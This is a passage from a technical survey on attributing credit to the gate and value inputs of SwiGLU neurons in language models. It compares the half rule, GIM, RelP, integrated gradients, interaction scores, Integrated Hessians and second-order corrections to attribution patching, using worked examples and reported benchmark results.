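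The midpoint method works only if one factor is the gate's *output*, SiLU(g). When the gate and the value both go from low to high, SiLU(g) rises from −0.14 to 1.76, with a midpoint of 0.81, and the value u rises by 3, with a midpoint of 1.5. The value gets 0.81 × 3 = 2.43 and the gate's output gets 1.5 × 1.90 = 2.86, which sum to 5.28. This splits the interaction term in the exact expansion of the product evenly between the two. Using the midpoint of the gate *input*, g = −0.5, gives a total of only 1.38, because SiLU is far from linear between −3 and 2.

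When the integral includes the curve, its accuracy depends on the number of steps. Arora and colleagues approximated the integral with ten gradients, each taken at the end of one of ten equal intervals. On the example neuron's path from both inputs low to both high, the same scheme gives 0.86 to the value and 5.56 to the gate, for a total of 6.42, which is over a fifth too high. With too few steps, then, the credits from a complete method can fail to add up to the change in output. This isn't an estimate of the error in Arora and colleagues' experiments, because their paths varied one neuron's output at a time, not the two inputs of a gated neuron.

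### Dual Path Attribution and GIM

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) makes the split adjustable. Its method is also called Dual Path Attribution, after the title of another version of the paper. The method carries the unembedding vector of the token being explained backwards through a SwiGLU transformer along two paths. On the value path, it treats the gate's output as a constant. On the gate path, it treats the value input as a constant and SiLU(g) as g times a constant, as in the identity rule. It then multiplies the two results by weights that sum to 1.

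With a weight of p on the value path, the example neuron's value gets 5.28·p and its gate gets 5.28·(1 − p). The default, p = 0.5, gives the same split as the identity and half rules, and p = 1 is equivalent to freezing the gate. Any p conserves the total at the gated neuron.

Jantsch and colleagues varied these weights, along with similar weights for the value path in attention layers, on Known 1000, a dataset of factual statements. Scores for input tokens were most accurate with 50% to 70% of the weight on the value paths, while scores for attention heads and neurons were best at about 20%. They chose 50% as the most stable compromise. These two optima are hard to reconcile with a single correct division of credit, but the sweep changed the attention and MLP weights together, so it can't isolate the effect of the MLP gate.

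To test the default, they ranked the attention heads and MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct together. They then zeroed either the highest-ranked components or all the others, and measured the probability of the correct token as a percentage of its original value. A good ranking leaves little probability in the first case and a lot in the second, so they scored each method by the difference, averaged over different numbers of components. On Known 1000, the default scored 123.5 and attribution patching scored 81.4. Scores can exceed 100 because keeping only helpful components can raise the probability above its original level. On a name-identification task, the default scored 86.9 and attribution patching 84.4, but simply ranking attention heads by activation strength beat both with 92.9.

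GIM (gradient interaction modifications), a method by Edin and colleagues, halves gradients at three kinds of product: queries and keys, attention weights and values, and the gate and value in MLP layers. It also freezes the divisor in normalisation layers and changes the gradient of the softmax function in attention. GIM has no separate rule for SiLU, so the example neuron would get unequal scores of 3.27 and 2.64.

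GIM is the only paper here that tests halving alone. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Edin and colleagues removed the highest-scoring words from the prompt and measured how much the model's output fell, as a fraction of the original. A larger fall means the model relied more on those words.

| Model | Gradient times input | With halving |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.18 | 0.38 |
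| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Halving helped in all five models, and Edin and colleagues report that it helps much more when combined with frozen normalisation. But they applied halving to all three kinds of product at once, so some or all of the benefit could come from attention.

### RelP compared with activation patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with actual activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts. The prompts follow templates such as "B and A went to the shop. B gave a book to", where the model should continue with A's name. The second prompt in each pair swaps the two names. They patched the output of one whole MLP layer at a time and correlated the measured effects with each method's estimates.

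| Model | Gated MLP | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | No | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large | No | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-410M | No | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Yes | 0.717 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B | Yes | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Gemma2-2B | Yes | 0.910 | 0.952 |

The largest improvement was in GPT-2 Large, whose MLP layers have no gates, so the gain must come from the identity rule, the frozen normalisation divisor or both. The gated models improved less, and in Qwen2-7B even RelP's estimates match the true effects only moderately. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't test the gated models without the half rule.

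Correlation is also a weak test here, because it stays the same whether the estimates are all half the true effect or all twice it. Halving mainly affects the scale of the scores, so a high correlation can't show that the scale is right.

### Finding small groups of neurons in Llama 3.1

The most direct evidence on gated neurons comes from Arora and colleagues, who used RelP to look for circuits (small sets of neurons that account for a particular behaviour) in the Llama 3.1 8B base model. They studied subject–verb agreement, such as continuing "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has". They used four tasks with different sentence structures, each with 300 sentence pairs for computing scores and 40 held-out pairs for testing. L was the difference between the logits of the two verb forms.

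For each task, they ranked neurons by average score, counting a neuron separately at each token position, and kept the top k as the circuit. They then replaced every other neuron's activation with its dataset mean. If the circuit is good, L should stay close to its original value. They also did the reverse, replacing the circuit's neurons and keeping the rest, which should remove most of the behaviour. They call this second measure "completeness", but it is unrelated to whether attributions sum to the output.

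With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to give nearly perfect results on both measures. Integrated gradients with ten steps needed more neurons to reach similar results, and it took ten backward passes instead of one. RelP kept its advantage when Arora and colleagues computed scores from single sentences with a baseline of zero, which is the case the completeness proof covers.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' earlier RelP paper found neurons much less efficient. It needed roughly 1,500 neurons to explain half of a similar behaviour in Pythia-70M. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons wrongly scored the entries of the MLP layer's output vector, after the down projection. In their tests with integrated gradients, scoring post-activations before the down projection made circuits about 100 times smaller. The results also aren't directly comparable because Pythia-70M is a much smaller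 model without gates.

They also tested whether the selected neurons had sensible roles. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they kept neurons whose score was at least 0.5% of the sum of the five largest logits, the total being explained. From the resulting 257 neurons, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. They chose the 23 neurons by hand, but ran the interventions on the original model, without the modified gradients.

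RelP's advantage over ordinary gradients may not extend to larger components. On a benchmark that scores attention heads and whole MLP layers, RelP had an average error of 0.08 in Llama 3.1, the same as a method based on ordinary attribution patching.

### Whether an equal split is meaningful

The main objection to the half rule is that an equal share of the output doesn't match the effect of any intervention on an AND-like neuron. Setting either input of the example neuron to zero lowers the output by the full 5.28, but the half rule assigns each input only 2.64. An analyst who reads the half-rule score as the effect of removing an input will underestimate that effect by half.

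The error grows along a chain of gated neurons. Suppose neuron A alone supplies the gate input of neuron B, B alone supplies that of C, and C alone supplies that of D, while the value inputs come from elsewhere. Removing A then reduces D's output to zero, but the half rule passes on half of the credit at each gate, so A gets only an eighth of the credit for D's output.

Leaving out the half rule causes a different error when one feature drives both inputs. Suppose a feature supplies a fraction p of both g and u, and σ(g) stays fixed. Removing the feature leaves (1 − p)² of the output, so the output falls by a fraction 2p − p². The half rule gives the feature a score of p, and the identity rule alone gives it 2p.

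| What the feature supplies | True loss | Identity and half rules | Identity rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of both inputs | 19% | 10% | 20% |
| All of both inputs | 100% | 100% | 200% |
| All of the gate, none of the value | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The half rule matches the effect of removing a feature only when that feature supplies all of both the gate and the value. The unhalved score is closer for small contributions, which are probably the usual case because many components write to the residual stream. Neither rule matches removal for every feature, because removal effects don't generally add up to the output of a product, while complete scores must.

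Defenders of the half rule can reply that ranking neurons doesn't require accurate removal effects. If the rule halves the scores of all the important neurons, their order stays the same, and completeness keeps long paths from dominating just because they pass through many products. The Llama results support this, since the top-ranked neurons reproduced the model's behaviour when Arora and colleagues kept them as a group. The rule is still less reliable for the chain of gates, where it reduces A's score more than D's.

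But Arora and colleagues scored and ablated each neuron as a whole, so their test would give the same result whatever share of a neuron's credit went to its gate. A successful ranking therefore isn't evidence that the credit was divided correctly between the neuron's inputs. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their method. It discards the second-order terms that describe how inputs combine, so they expect it to be less accurate for components that interact strongly.

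Suppose the example neuron's gate input were about 2 on every prompt in real text, so that the gate never closed. The neuron would then be nearly linear in its value input, and the gate would explain none of the differences in its output. The identity and half rules would still give half the credit to the gate, since they use only the current values of g and u. Integrated gradients with a baseline of g = 2 and u = 0 would give all the credit to the value, but an analyst can choose that baseline only after looking at how the gate behaves on other prompts.

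## Measuring the joint effect of the gate and the value

The half rule divides the example neuron's output between the gate and the value, but the shares don't show that the neuron needs both. An interaction score measures this dependence by comparing the effect of changing both inputs with the sum of the effects of changing each one alone.

### A two-by-two experiment

Choose an "off" and an "on" value for each input and record the output in all four combinations. The interaction is

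I = h(both on) − h(only gate on) − h(only value on) + h(both off)

The example neuron has off values g = −3 and u = 0 and on values g = 2 and u = 3, so I = 5.28 − 0 + 0.43 + 0 = 5.71. For any SwiGLU neuron, I equals ΔS·Δu, the term that a first-order score leaves out. I is zero for a neuron that only adds its inputs.

The sign of I also separates different kinds of combination. If each input contributes 0 or 1, the results are:

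| Rule | Both on | One on | Both off | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| XOR (exactly one) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Swapping "on" and "off" for one of the two inputs reverses the sign of I, so a score means little unless the analyst reports which state counts as on.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) applied a similar test to connections between a model's components, removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing one connection changed the output about as much as removing two when the component was identified as an AND gate, but had little effect when it was identified as an OR gate.

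### Patching the gate and the value separately

On a real neuron, the experiment needs a clean prompt and a second prompt that supplies the other values of g and u. The analyst records both inputs on both prompts, then returns to the clean prompt and runs the model three more times:

| Run on the clean prompt | Neuron's output |
|---|---|
| No patch | SiLU(g_clean)·u_clean |
| Patch the gate | SiLU(g_other)·u_clean |
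| Patch the value | SiLU(g_clean)·u_other |
| Patch both | SiLU(g_other)·u_other |

The interaction in L is L(both) − L(gate) − L(value) + L(clean). Measuring it takes three patched runs for each neuron at each token position, compared with one for ordinary activation patching.

ΔS·Δu·∂L/∂h approximates the interaction in L and takes less compute, where ΔS and Δu come from the two states already recorded. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every neuron at once. It is exact for the neuron and linearizes only the downstream network. Rescaling the value and output weights does not change it.

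The full experiment on L can be misleading because it includes any interaction that the downstream network creates. Suppose L rises with h up to 3 and then stays flat. The example neuron's interaction in L is then 3.43 instead of 5.71. The additive neuron from the earlier comparison, whose own interaction is zero, has an interaction of −2.28 in L and looks like an OR. Measuring the interaction in h as well shows whether the neuron itself creates it.

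When the replacement values are averages, the result can depend on where the average is taken. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) studied a direction in small language models that relates to whether a statement is true. In SwiGLU models, it froze either the gate or the value across a band of layers by replacing the activations at the last token with their mean over a pair of prompts. Freezing the value restored two to eight times as much of the signal as freezing the gate. But the sign of the gate result reversed when the average was taken before the activation function instead of after.

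In the example neuron, the mean of the two gate inputs is −0.5, and SiLU(−0.5) is −0.19. The mean of the two gate outputs is 0.81. With u at 3, replacing the gate input with its mean gives a neuron output of −0.57, while replacing the gate output with its mean gives 2.43. The two choices are equivalent when the replacement comes from a single prompt.

### The mixed second derivative

The local counterpart of I is the mixed second derivative from earlier, ∂²h/∂g∂u = SiLU′(g). Multiplying it by Δg·Δu, which is 15 for the example neuron, gives an estimate of the interaction that depends heavily on where the analyst takes the derivative:

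| Gate input | SiLU′(g) | Estimated interaction |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.088 | −1.32 |
| −1.28 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 7.50 |
| 2 | 1.091 | 16.36 |
| Average from −3 to 2 | 0.381 | 5.71 |

The mixed derivative is close to zero when the gate is closed, so it can underestimate the joint effect of a change that opens the gate. Averaging the slope over the gate's path removes this error, as it does for a first-order score.

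### Two features that feed both inputs

In a real model, the features in the residual stream rarely line up neatly with one input each. Suppose that one unit of feature a raises the gate input by g_a and the value input by u_a, while one unit of feature b raises them by g_b and u_b. (This treats the divisor in the normalisation layer as fixed; otherwise normalisation adds interactions of its own.) The gradient for a is

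∂h/∂a = SiLU′(g)·g_a·u + SiLU(g)·u_a

Differentiating again with respect to b gives the local joint effect:

∂²h/∂a∂b = SiLU′(g)·(g_a·u_b + g_b·u_a) + SiLU″(g)·u·g_a·g_b

The first term arises because the neuron multiplies the gate by the value. One feature changes the gate while the other changes the value, and the term includes both ways of assigning those roles. The second term arises because SiLU is curved, so when both features change the gate input, the effect of one depends on the other. An ungated neuron has only this second kind of term, f″(z)·z_a·z_b, where z_a and z_b are the features' effects on its pre-activation. The gated neuron has no term in u_a·u_b, so two features that feed only the value input never interact inside it.

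For example, let a be the verb signal, which feeds only the gate (g_a = 1, u_a = 0), and let b be the "review" signal, which feeds the value and also, more weakly, the gate (g_b = 0.5, u_b = 1). With u at 3:

| Gate input | Product term | Curve term | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.09 | −0.05 | −0.14 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.08 | 1.17 |

The curve term is larger near the threshold, and the product term dominates once the gate is open. An analyst who sees a joint effect near the threshold therefore can't assume that one feature acts through the gate and the other through the value.

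These second derivatives carry a lot of information about the weights. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) recovers the weights of SwiGLU and GeGLU blocks, and one stage of its method is a decomposition based on the gate function's first and second derivatives.

### Integrated Hessians

The matrix of all second derivatives of a function is its Hessian. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, averaged second derivatives along a path from a baseline to the input, much as integrated gradients averages first derivatives. They noticed that an integrated-gradients score is itself a differentiable function of the inputs, so one can apply the method to its own output. The result, Integrated Hessians, indicates how much feature j contributed to the importance of feature i. For two different features,

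Γ(i, j) = Δx_i·Δx_j × average of αβ·∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j

where α and β each range from 0 to 1, and the second derivative comes from the point a fraction αβ of the way along the path. Each feature also has a self term, Γ(i, i), which includes an average of first derivatives. All the entries together sum to the change in output from the baseline.

A network that computes XOR shows why the path matters. Its output is flat around each of the four inputs, so the Hessian there is zero. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero also gives both features a score of zero when both are on, the same as when both are off. For the input with both on, Integrated Hessians assigns 5.48 to each feature's self term and −5.48 to each of the two cross terms, which shows that the features cancel each other.

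The method relies on second derivatives. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and the method would find no interactions. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth approximation, when computing the explanation, without retraining the network. GELU and SiLU networks don't need this replacement. In a gated neuron with a ReLU gate, the product term would still be nonzero, because its mixed derivative is 1 whenever the gate is open, but the curve term would be zero.

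Integrated Hessians doesn't measure the same quantity as the two-by-two experiment. Both methods can divide the example neuron's change from both inputs low to both high:

| Part of the change | Two-by-two experiment | Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|
| Gate alone | 0 | 3.74 |
| Value alone | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| Gate and value together | 5.71 | 1.97 |
| Total | 5.28 | 5.28 |

The interaction of 1.97 is the sum of two equal cross terms. Janizek and colleagues interpret a self term as a feature's main effect after subtracting its interactions, but here the gate's self term is 3.74 even though opening the gate has no effect while the value is zero. Both inputs move together along the path, so the value has already risen by the time the gate opens. The gate therefore has a non-zero gradient, and part of that goes into its self term. Even for a pure product that starts from zero, the cross terms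 together get only half of the output.

The method still distinguishes the gated neuron from an additive one, whose cross terms are always zero. But an analyst who wants to know what each input would do alone should use the two-by-two experiment.

Janizek and colleagues mostly applied the method to whole inputs, such as the words of a sentence. For "this movie was not bad", a transformer that correctly predicted positive sentiment had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". This interaction score covers every layer between the words and the prediction, so it can't show whether the model combined the two words in an MLP neuron or in attention.

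### Bilinear layers

In a bilinear layer, where h = g·u, the slope of the gate function is 1 and its second derivative is 0, so the joint effect of two features reduces to

g_a·u_b + g_b·u_a

This depends only on the weights, not on the current input, so pairwise effects within the layer can't be distorted by taking a derivative at an unrepresentative point. The ordinary first-order gradient still changes from prompt to prompt.

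Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, used this property to analyse trained models. For any direction in the layer's output, they add up the neurons' contributions to get a symmetric matrix Q, and the output in that direction is xᵀQx. Each entry of Q gives the interaction between a pair of input coordinates. They then find the eigenvectors v_i of Q and their eigenvalues λ_i, which turn the output into a sum of separate squares:

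xᵀQx = Σ λ_i·(v_i·x)²

In this form no eigenvector interacts with any other, and the ones with the largest eigenvalues give the best short approximation to Q.

Their main language example comes from a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into more interpretable features. One output feature is active on negation words such as "not" and promotes positive words such as "good". Its largest interactions resemble an AND, in which features for negative sentiment interact strongly with features for negation but neither kind has much effect alone.

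The matrix for this feature has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative eigenvalue, −0.66. A short identity explains why an AND produces such a pair:

a·b = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)²

If only one of a and b is present, the two squares are equal and cancel, and if both are present in equal amounts, only the first square remains. In the trained model, an approximation using only these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, but they also tested many other features in models of up to 335 million parameters. For most of those features, an approximation using two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active.

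That figure depends partly on the autoencoder. In a separate test, training the autoencoder for 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error barely changed. Interpreting the interactions in the weights still requires features learned from data. The weights also don't indicate how often two interacting features occur together in real text.

### What removing the activation function costs

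Like Shazeer, Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers perform only slightly worse than SwiGLU. They compared six-layer models with about 30 million parameters:

| Loss after | Bilinear | ReLU gate | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal training data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Equal training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's loss with 6% less data, but each training step took longer. A faster implementation of SwiGLU could restore this advantage. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, a forum post, reports that 500-million-parameter models with bilinear layers and modified attention needed about 4% more data than the standard design. Allowing for caveats, its author estimates that these models are between 15% worse and 10% better than the standard design.

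Most deployed models use a gate with an activation function, and *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) concludes that obtaining a bilinear layer requires training from scratch. But Pearce and colleagues had some success converting TinyLlama, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters. They gradually lowered the β in z·σ(βz) from 1 to 0, where the function becomes the line z/2. After 400 million tokens of further training, the loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained for equally long with its normal gates, and the gap was still closing. This is a single run, and the converted model is a different network, so its interaction matrices may not describe how the original TinyLlama worked.

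Another option is to fit a quadratic function to each layer without changing the model. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) derives formulas for the best such fit to plain and gated layers, assuming normally distributed inputs, and tests the approach on simple image classifiers. For a single SwiGLU neuron whose gate input g and value u are independent standard normal variables, the best quadratic fit is about (0.21 + 0.5g)·u, which captures 82% of the variance in the output. But at g = −3 and u = 3 it gives −3.9, while the true output is −0.43. The fit replaces the gate's threshold with a straight line, so it is least accurate for the rare gate inputs far from zero.

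### Other scores based on pairs or curvature

Several methods from 2026 measure something close to a pairwise interaction, but not its effect on the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits an MLP's up-projection matrix into components and scores how often two components both contribute strongly to the same neuron's pre-activation. In the first layer, many of the large scores involved a few components that interacted with nearly all the others. As noted in the paper, the scores don't measure how much an interaction changes the model's output. For example, if two components contributed only to the value input of a SwiGLU neuron, their contributions would simply add, however often they occurred together.

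*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) instead picks the feature that contributes most to a neuron on a given token and treats the other features' contributions as a source of error. This measures how badly a one-feature description of the neuron might fail. It doesn't show whether the other features strengthen the dominant one, cancel it or act as a condition for it.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) scores each token in a prompt by combining a curvature score, a measure of attention flow, and the change in the model's prediction when the token is masked. The curvature score adds up the absolute values of second derivatives taken only with respect to the token's own embedding (the vector that represents it at the model's input). It therefore doesn't score pairs of tokens and can't show whether two tokens support or oppose each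 other.

Such a score can miss a token that contributes to a SwiGLU neuron's output. If a token affects only the value input, its own second derivative through that neuron is zero, because h is linear in u. The curvature score would then give the token no credit through that neuron, even if the neuron's large output depended on it.

SoftPlus is nearly flat far to the left of its threshold, so its first and second derivatives are both tiny there. Pramanik and colleagues nevertheless use a SoftPlus unit in this region to argue that second derivatives remain informative when gradients vanish. Between z = −10 and z = 2, the unit's output rises by 2.13, but an estimate from the first and second derivatives at −10 predicts a rise of only 0.004. HETA takes its second derivatives at the given input, so its curvature term has the same weakness as the mixed derivative of a closed gate. Its masking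 term may compensate, since it measures the effect of an actual change.

### Many pairs, and conditions on three features

Each gated neuron has one gate and one value, so the number of gate–value interactions grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The number of feature pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of features. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, and 10,000 features form about 50 million. One Hessian-vector product, the calculation that Zhang and Wang use to correct attribution patching, gives the local interaction of one feature with all the others. Covering every pair takes one such product per feature, and Integrated Hessians repeats the work at many points along the path.

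Pairwise scores can also miss the condition that matters. Suppose the example neuron's gate opens only when two features, a and b, are both present, while a third feature, c, supplies the value:

g = −3 + 2.5a + 2.5b and u = 3c, where each feature is 0 or 1

With all three features present, the output is 5.28. Starting with all three absent, however, adding any one or two of them never raises the output above zero:

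| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| None, a, b, or a and b | 0 |
| c | −0.43 |
| a and c, or b and c | −0.57 |
| a, b and c | 5.28 |

The individual effects and pairwise interactions add up to a predicted output of −0.71. The missing 5.99 is a three-way interaction, which no pairwise score measured from the starting state includes. A single bilinear layer can't produce this pattern, but several in sequence can, because later layers multiply features that earlier layers have already combined.

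Some methods measure interactions in groups larger than pairs. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) extends the approach behind Integrated Hessians by applying an attribution method three times instead of two. *PolySAE* (2026) adds terms for pairs and triples of features to a sparse autoencoder, and finds triples in which the third feature narrows the meaning of the other two. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) gives a formula for the interaction among any set of patched components, and shows with attention heads in GPT-2 small that effects measured one head at a time do not always predict the effect of patching the heads together. The formula adds and subtracts the outputs for every subset of the components, so three components need eight runs, including the unpatched one, and ten need 1,024.

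## How large the error is in language models and where it arises

In the worked examples so far, L rose by one unit for each unit of the neuron's output, so every error came from the neuron itself. In a language model, the layers after the neuron are nonlinear too, and a gradient score adds error by treating them as linear. In tests that compare attribution patching with activation patching, errors range from about 1% to 69%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers patched and how they defined the error.

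### Early comparisons

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared attribution patching's estimates with the effects measured by activation patching on edges, the connections from one component's output to another's input. The estimates matched the measured effects poorly, and a straight-line fit explained only about a quarter of the variation (R² = 0.27). Even so, the estimates recovered known circuits better than an earlier automated search based on activation patching.

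Kramár and colleagues ranked components by estimated effect, patched them one at a time in that order, and counted the forward passes they needed to find the components with the largest true effects. In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching needed fewer passes than the alternatives they tried, such as patching random subsets of components.

Some important components still got scores near zero. In attention layers, the main cause was saturation. An attention head uses a softmax to turn its scores for earlier tokens into weights that sum to 1. When only one score varies, that token's weight is a logistic function of its score. Suppose a token has a weight of 0.99 and the second prompt lowers its score by 6. The weight falls to about 0.20, a drop of 0.79. The slope at 0.99 is only 0.0099, so the gradient predicts a drop of 0.06. AtP*, a modified method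 from Kramár and colleagues, recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. Similarly, scoring an MLP neuron at its post-activation computes the GELU or SiLU exactly and uses the gradient only from there onwards.

The other cause was cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output, through the residual stream, and its indirect effect, through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9. If the gradient puts the indirect effect at −9.9, an error of only 10%, the estimated total is 0.1 instead of 1. AtP* counters this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute scores. If a single layer carries the whole indirect effect, blocking it gives a score of 10, while blocking any other layer still gives 0.1. In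 a model with 36 layers, the average is about 0.38, which moves the component up the ranking.

On the Barcelona prompt described earlier, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the MLP neurons in Pythia-12B that plain attribution patching had missed most badly. For three of these neurons, the direct effect was 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times the total effect. The first two ratios are as expected if indirect effects cancel most of the direct effect. The third neuron has no direct effect, so any cancellation must be among its indirect paths. Cancellation also tends to depend on the prompt, so GradDrop helps less when scores are averaged over many prompts. Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching for neurons in that case.

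They scored ungated neurons at the post-activation, so their results leave out errors from the curve of each neuron's own activation function. They also compared only ranks, so an estimate that was half the true effect for every neuron would still do perfectly on their test.

### The second-order error and its correction

Zhang and Wang measured the size of the errors. When a patch changes a component's activation from a to a + δ, they split the error into two parts:

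true effect − estimate = ½·δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian of L with respect to that component's activation. If the activation is a single number, the first part is half the second derivative times δ². The remainder is at most C·‖δ‖³/6, where C is an upper bound on how fast the Hessian changes along the path. With C estimated from three points on each path, this bound held in 82% of the cases checked in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B.

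The first part can serve as a correction. Computing the full Hessian would take too much memory, but the correction needs only the product Hδ. To get it, Zhang and Wang compute the gradient, take its dot product with δ and differentiate the result once more. They then add ½·δᵀHδ to the first-order estimate. This Hessian-vector correction requires one extra backward pass.

The same quantity gives a warning sign, which they call the reliability score:

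reliability score = |½·δᵀHδ| / |first-order estimate|

A score of 0.3 means that the second-order term is 30% as large as the estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the attention heads and neurons whose relative error exceeded 50%. In total, it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had an error that large.

Both the score and the correction depend on the curvature at the starting point, which can be unrepresentative for the same reason as the slope. When the example gate moves from −3 to 2, the first-order estimate of the change in SiLU is −0.44. SiLU's second derivative at −3 is −0.032, which contributes another −0.40, so the corrected estimate of −0.84 is further from the true change of 1.90. The threshold would flag this gate because its reliability score is 0.92. It would not flag a gate that moves from −2.4 to 2, which has a score of about 0.001 because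 SiLU's slope is at its minimum at −2.4 and the second derivative there is almost zero. The first-order estimate for that move is −0.44, while the true change is 1.96.

For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the path into K equal steps and compute a new gradient and correction at the start of each. The limit on the remainder then shrinks by a factor of K². Five steps are enough for the example gate and give an estimate of 1.88.

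### Errors on attention heads

Zhang and Wang's main comparison covers attention heads in six models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. L is the log-probability of the correct next token. The comparison uses three kinds of task. In the names task, the model continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the second prompt swaps the names. In the years task, it completes a range such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In the facts task, it completes a factual statement. For years and facts, the second prompt replaces one token with a random one.

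Their main measure is the average absolute error on the five heads with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects. For attribution patching, it ranged from 7% to 69%. The table shows selected results in percent.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, 1 step | Corrected, 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | Integrated Hessians | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
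| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 10.2 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 34.1 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 65.9 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 8.1 | 24.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 10.5 | 25.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 44.4 | 77.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, years | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – | – | – |
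| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – | – | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – | – | 71.4 |

On the names task, a single correction more than doubled the error in Pythia-410M, where the patches are too large for one step, but five steps brought the error below its uncorrected level. In the other models, five steps removed 60% to 84% of the error on this task.

Such an error can change a head's rank. In GPT-2, a head that detects repeated names has a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. One correction step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, so the threshold of 0.3 would have flagged it.

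The error on the factual tasks is harder to explain. Integrated gradients, applied to one head at a time, should approach the exact effect of patching that head as the number of steps grows. With ten steps, the error was still 41% in Gemma-2-2B and 64% in Pythia-410M. The five-step correction has the same limit and gave almost the same errors. Because the two methods agree closely with each other but not with the measured effects, more steps are unlikely to help. Part of the error may come from something other than curvature, such as a mismatch between the integration path and the patch, but Zhang and Wang do not discuss this possibility.

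Attribution patching is also much more accurate for the typical head than these figures suggest. Over all heads and prompts, its median relative error was between 4% and 7% in the four models with such data, and one correction step reduced that error by 72% to 90%. Zhang and Wang describe those reductions in their text as changes in the error on the top five heads, but they match the medians. On the top five heads, the results of one step ranged from a 92% reduction in error to the doubling in Pythia-410M.

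### Comparison with other methods

With equal compute, the five-step correction and integrated gradients were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the correction did better on the other two. Integrated Hessians did worse than both on all nine. Its weight αβ on the Hessian averages ¼, half the weight a Taylor expansion requires. Janizek and colleagues designed the method to measure interactions, so the smaller weight is not a flaw in its intended use.

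GIM was significantly worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. But in a separate test on Pythia-410M, it lowered the median error over attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. It apparently improves estimates for ordinary heads but worsens them for the few heads with the largest effects.

The comparison of costs is less clear. Zhang and Wang count ten backward passes per head both for integrated gradients with ten steps and for the five-step correction. Yet they call integrated gradients infeasible for Llama-3.1-8B, at about 25 days of GPU time per task, while reporting results there for the five-step correction. Their explanation is that one Hessian-vector product can serve all components together. This saves a great deal of compute, but it changes the quantity. The entry for component i in a shared product is

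δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + the sum over all other components j of δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

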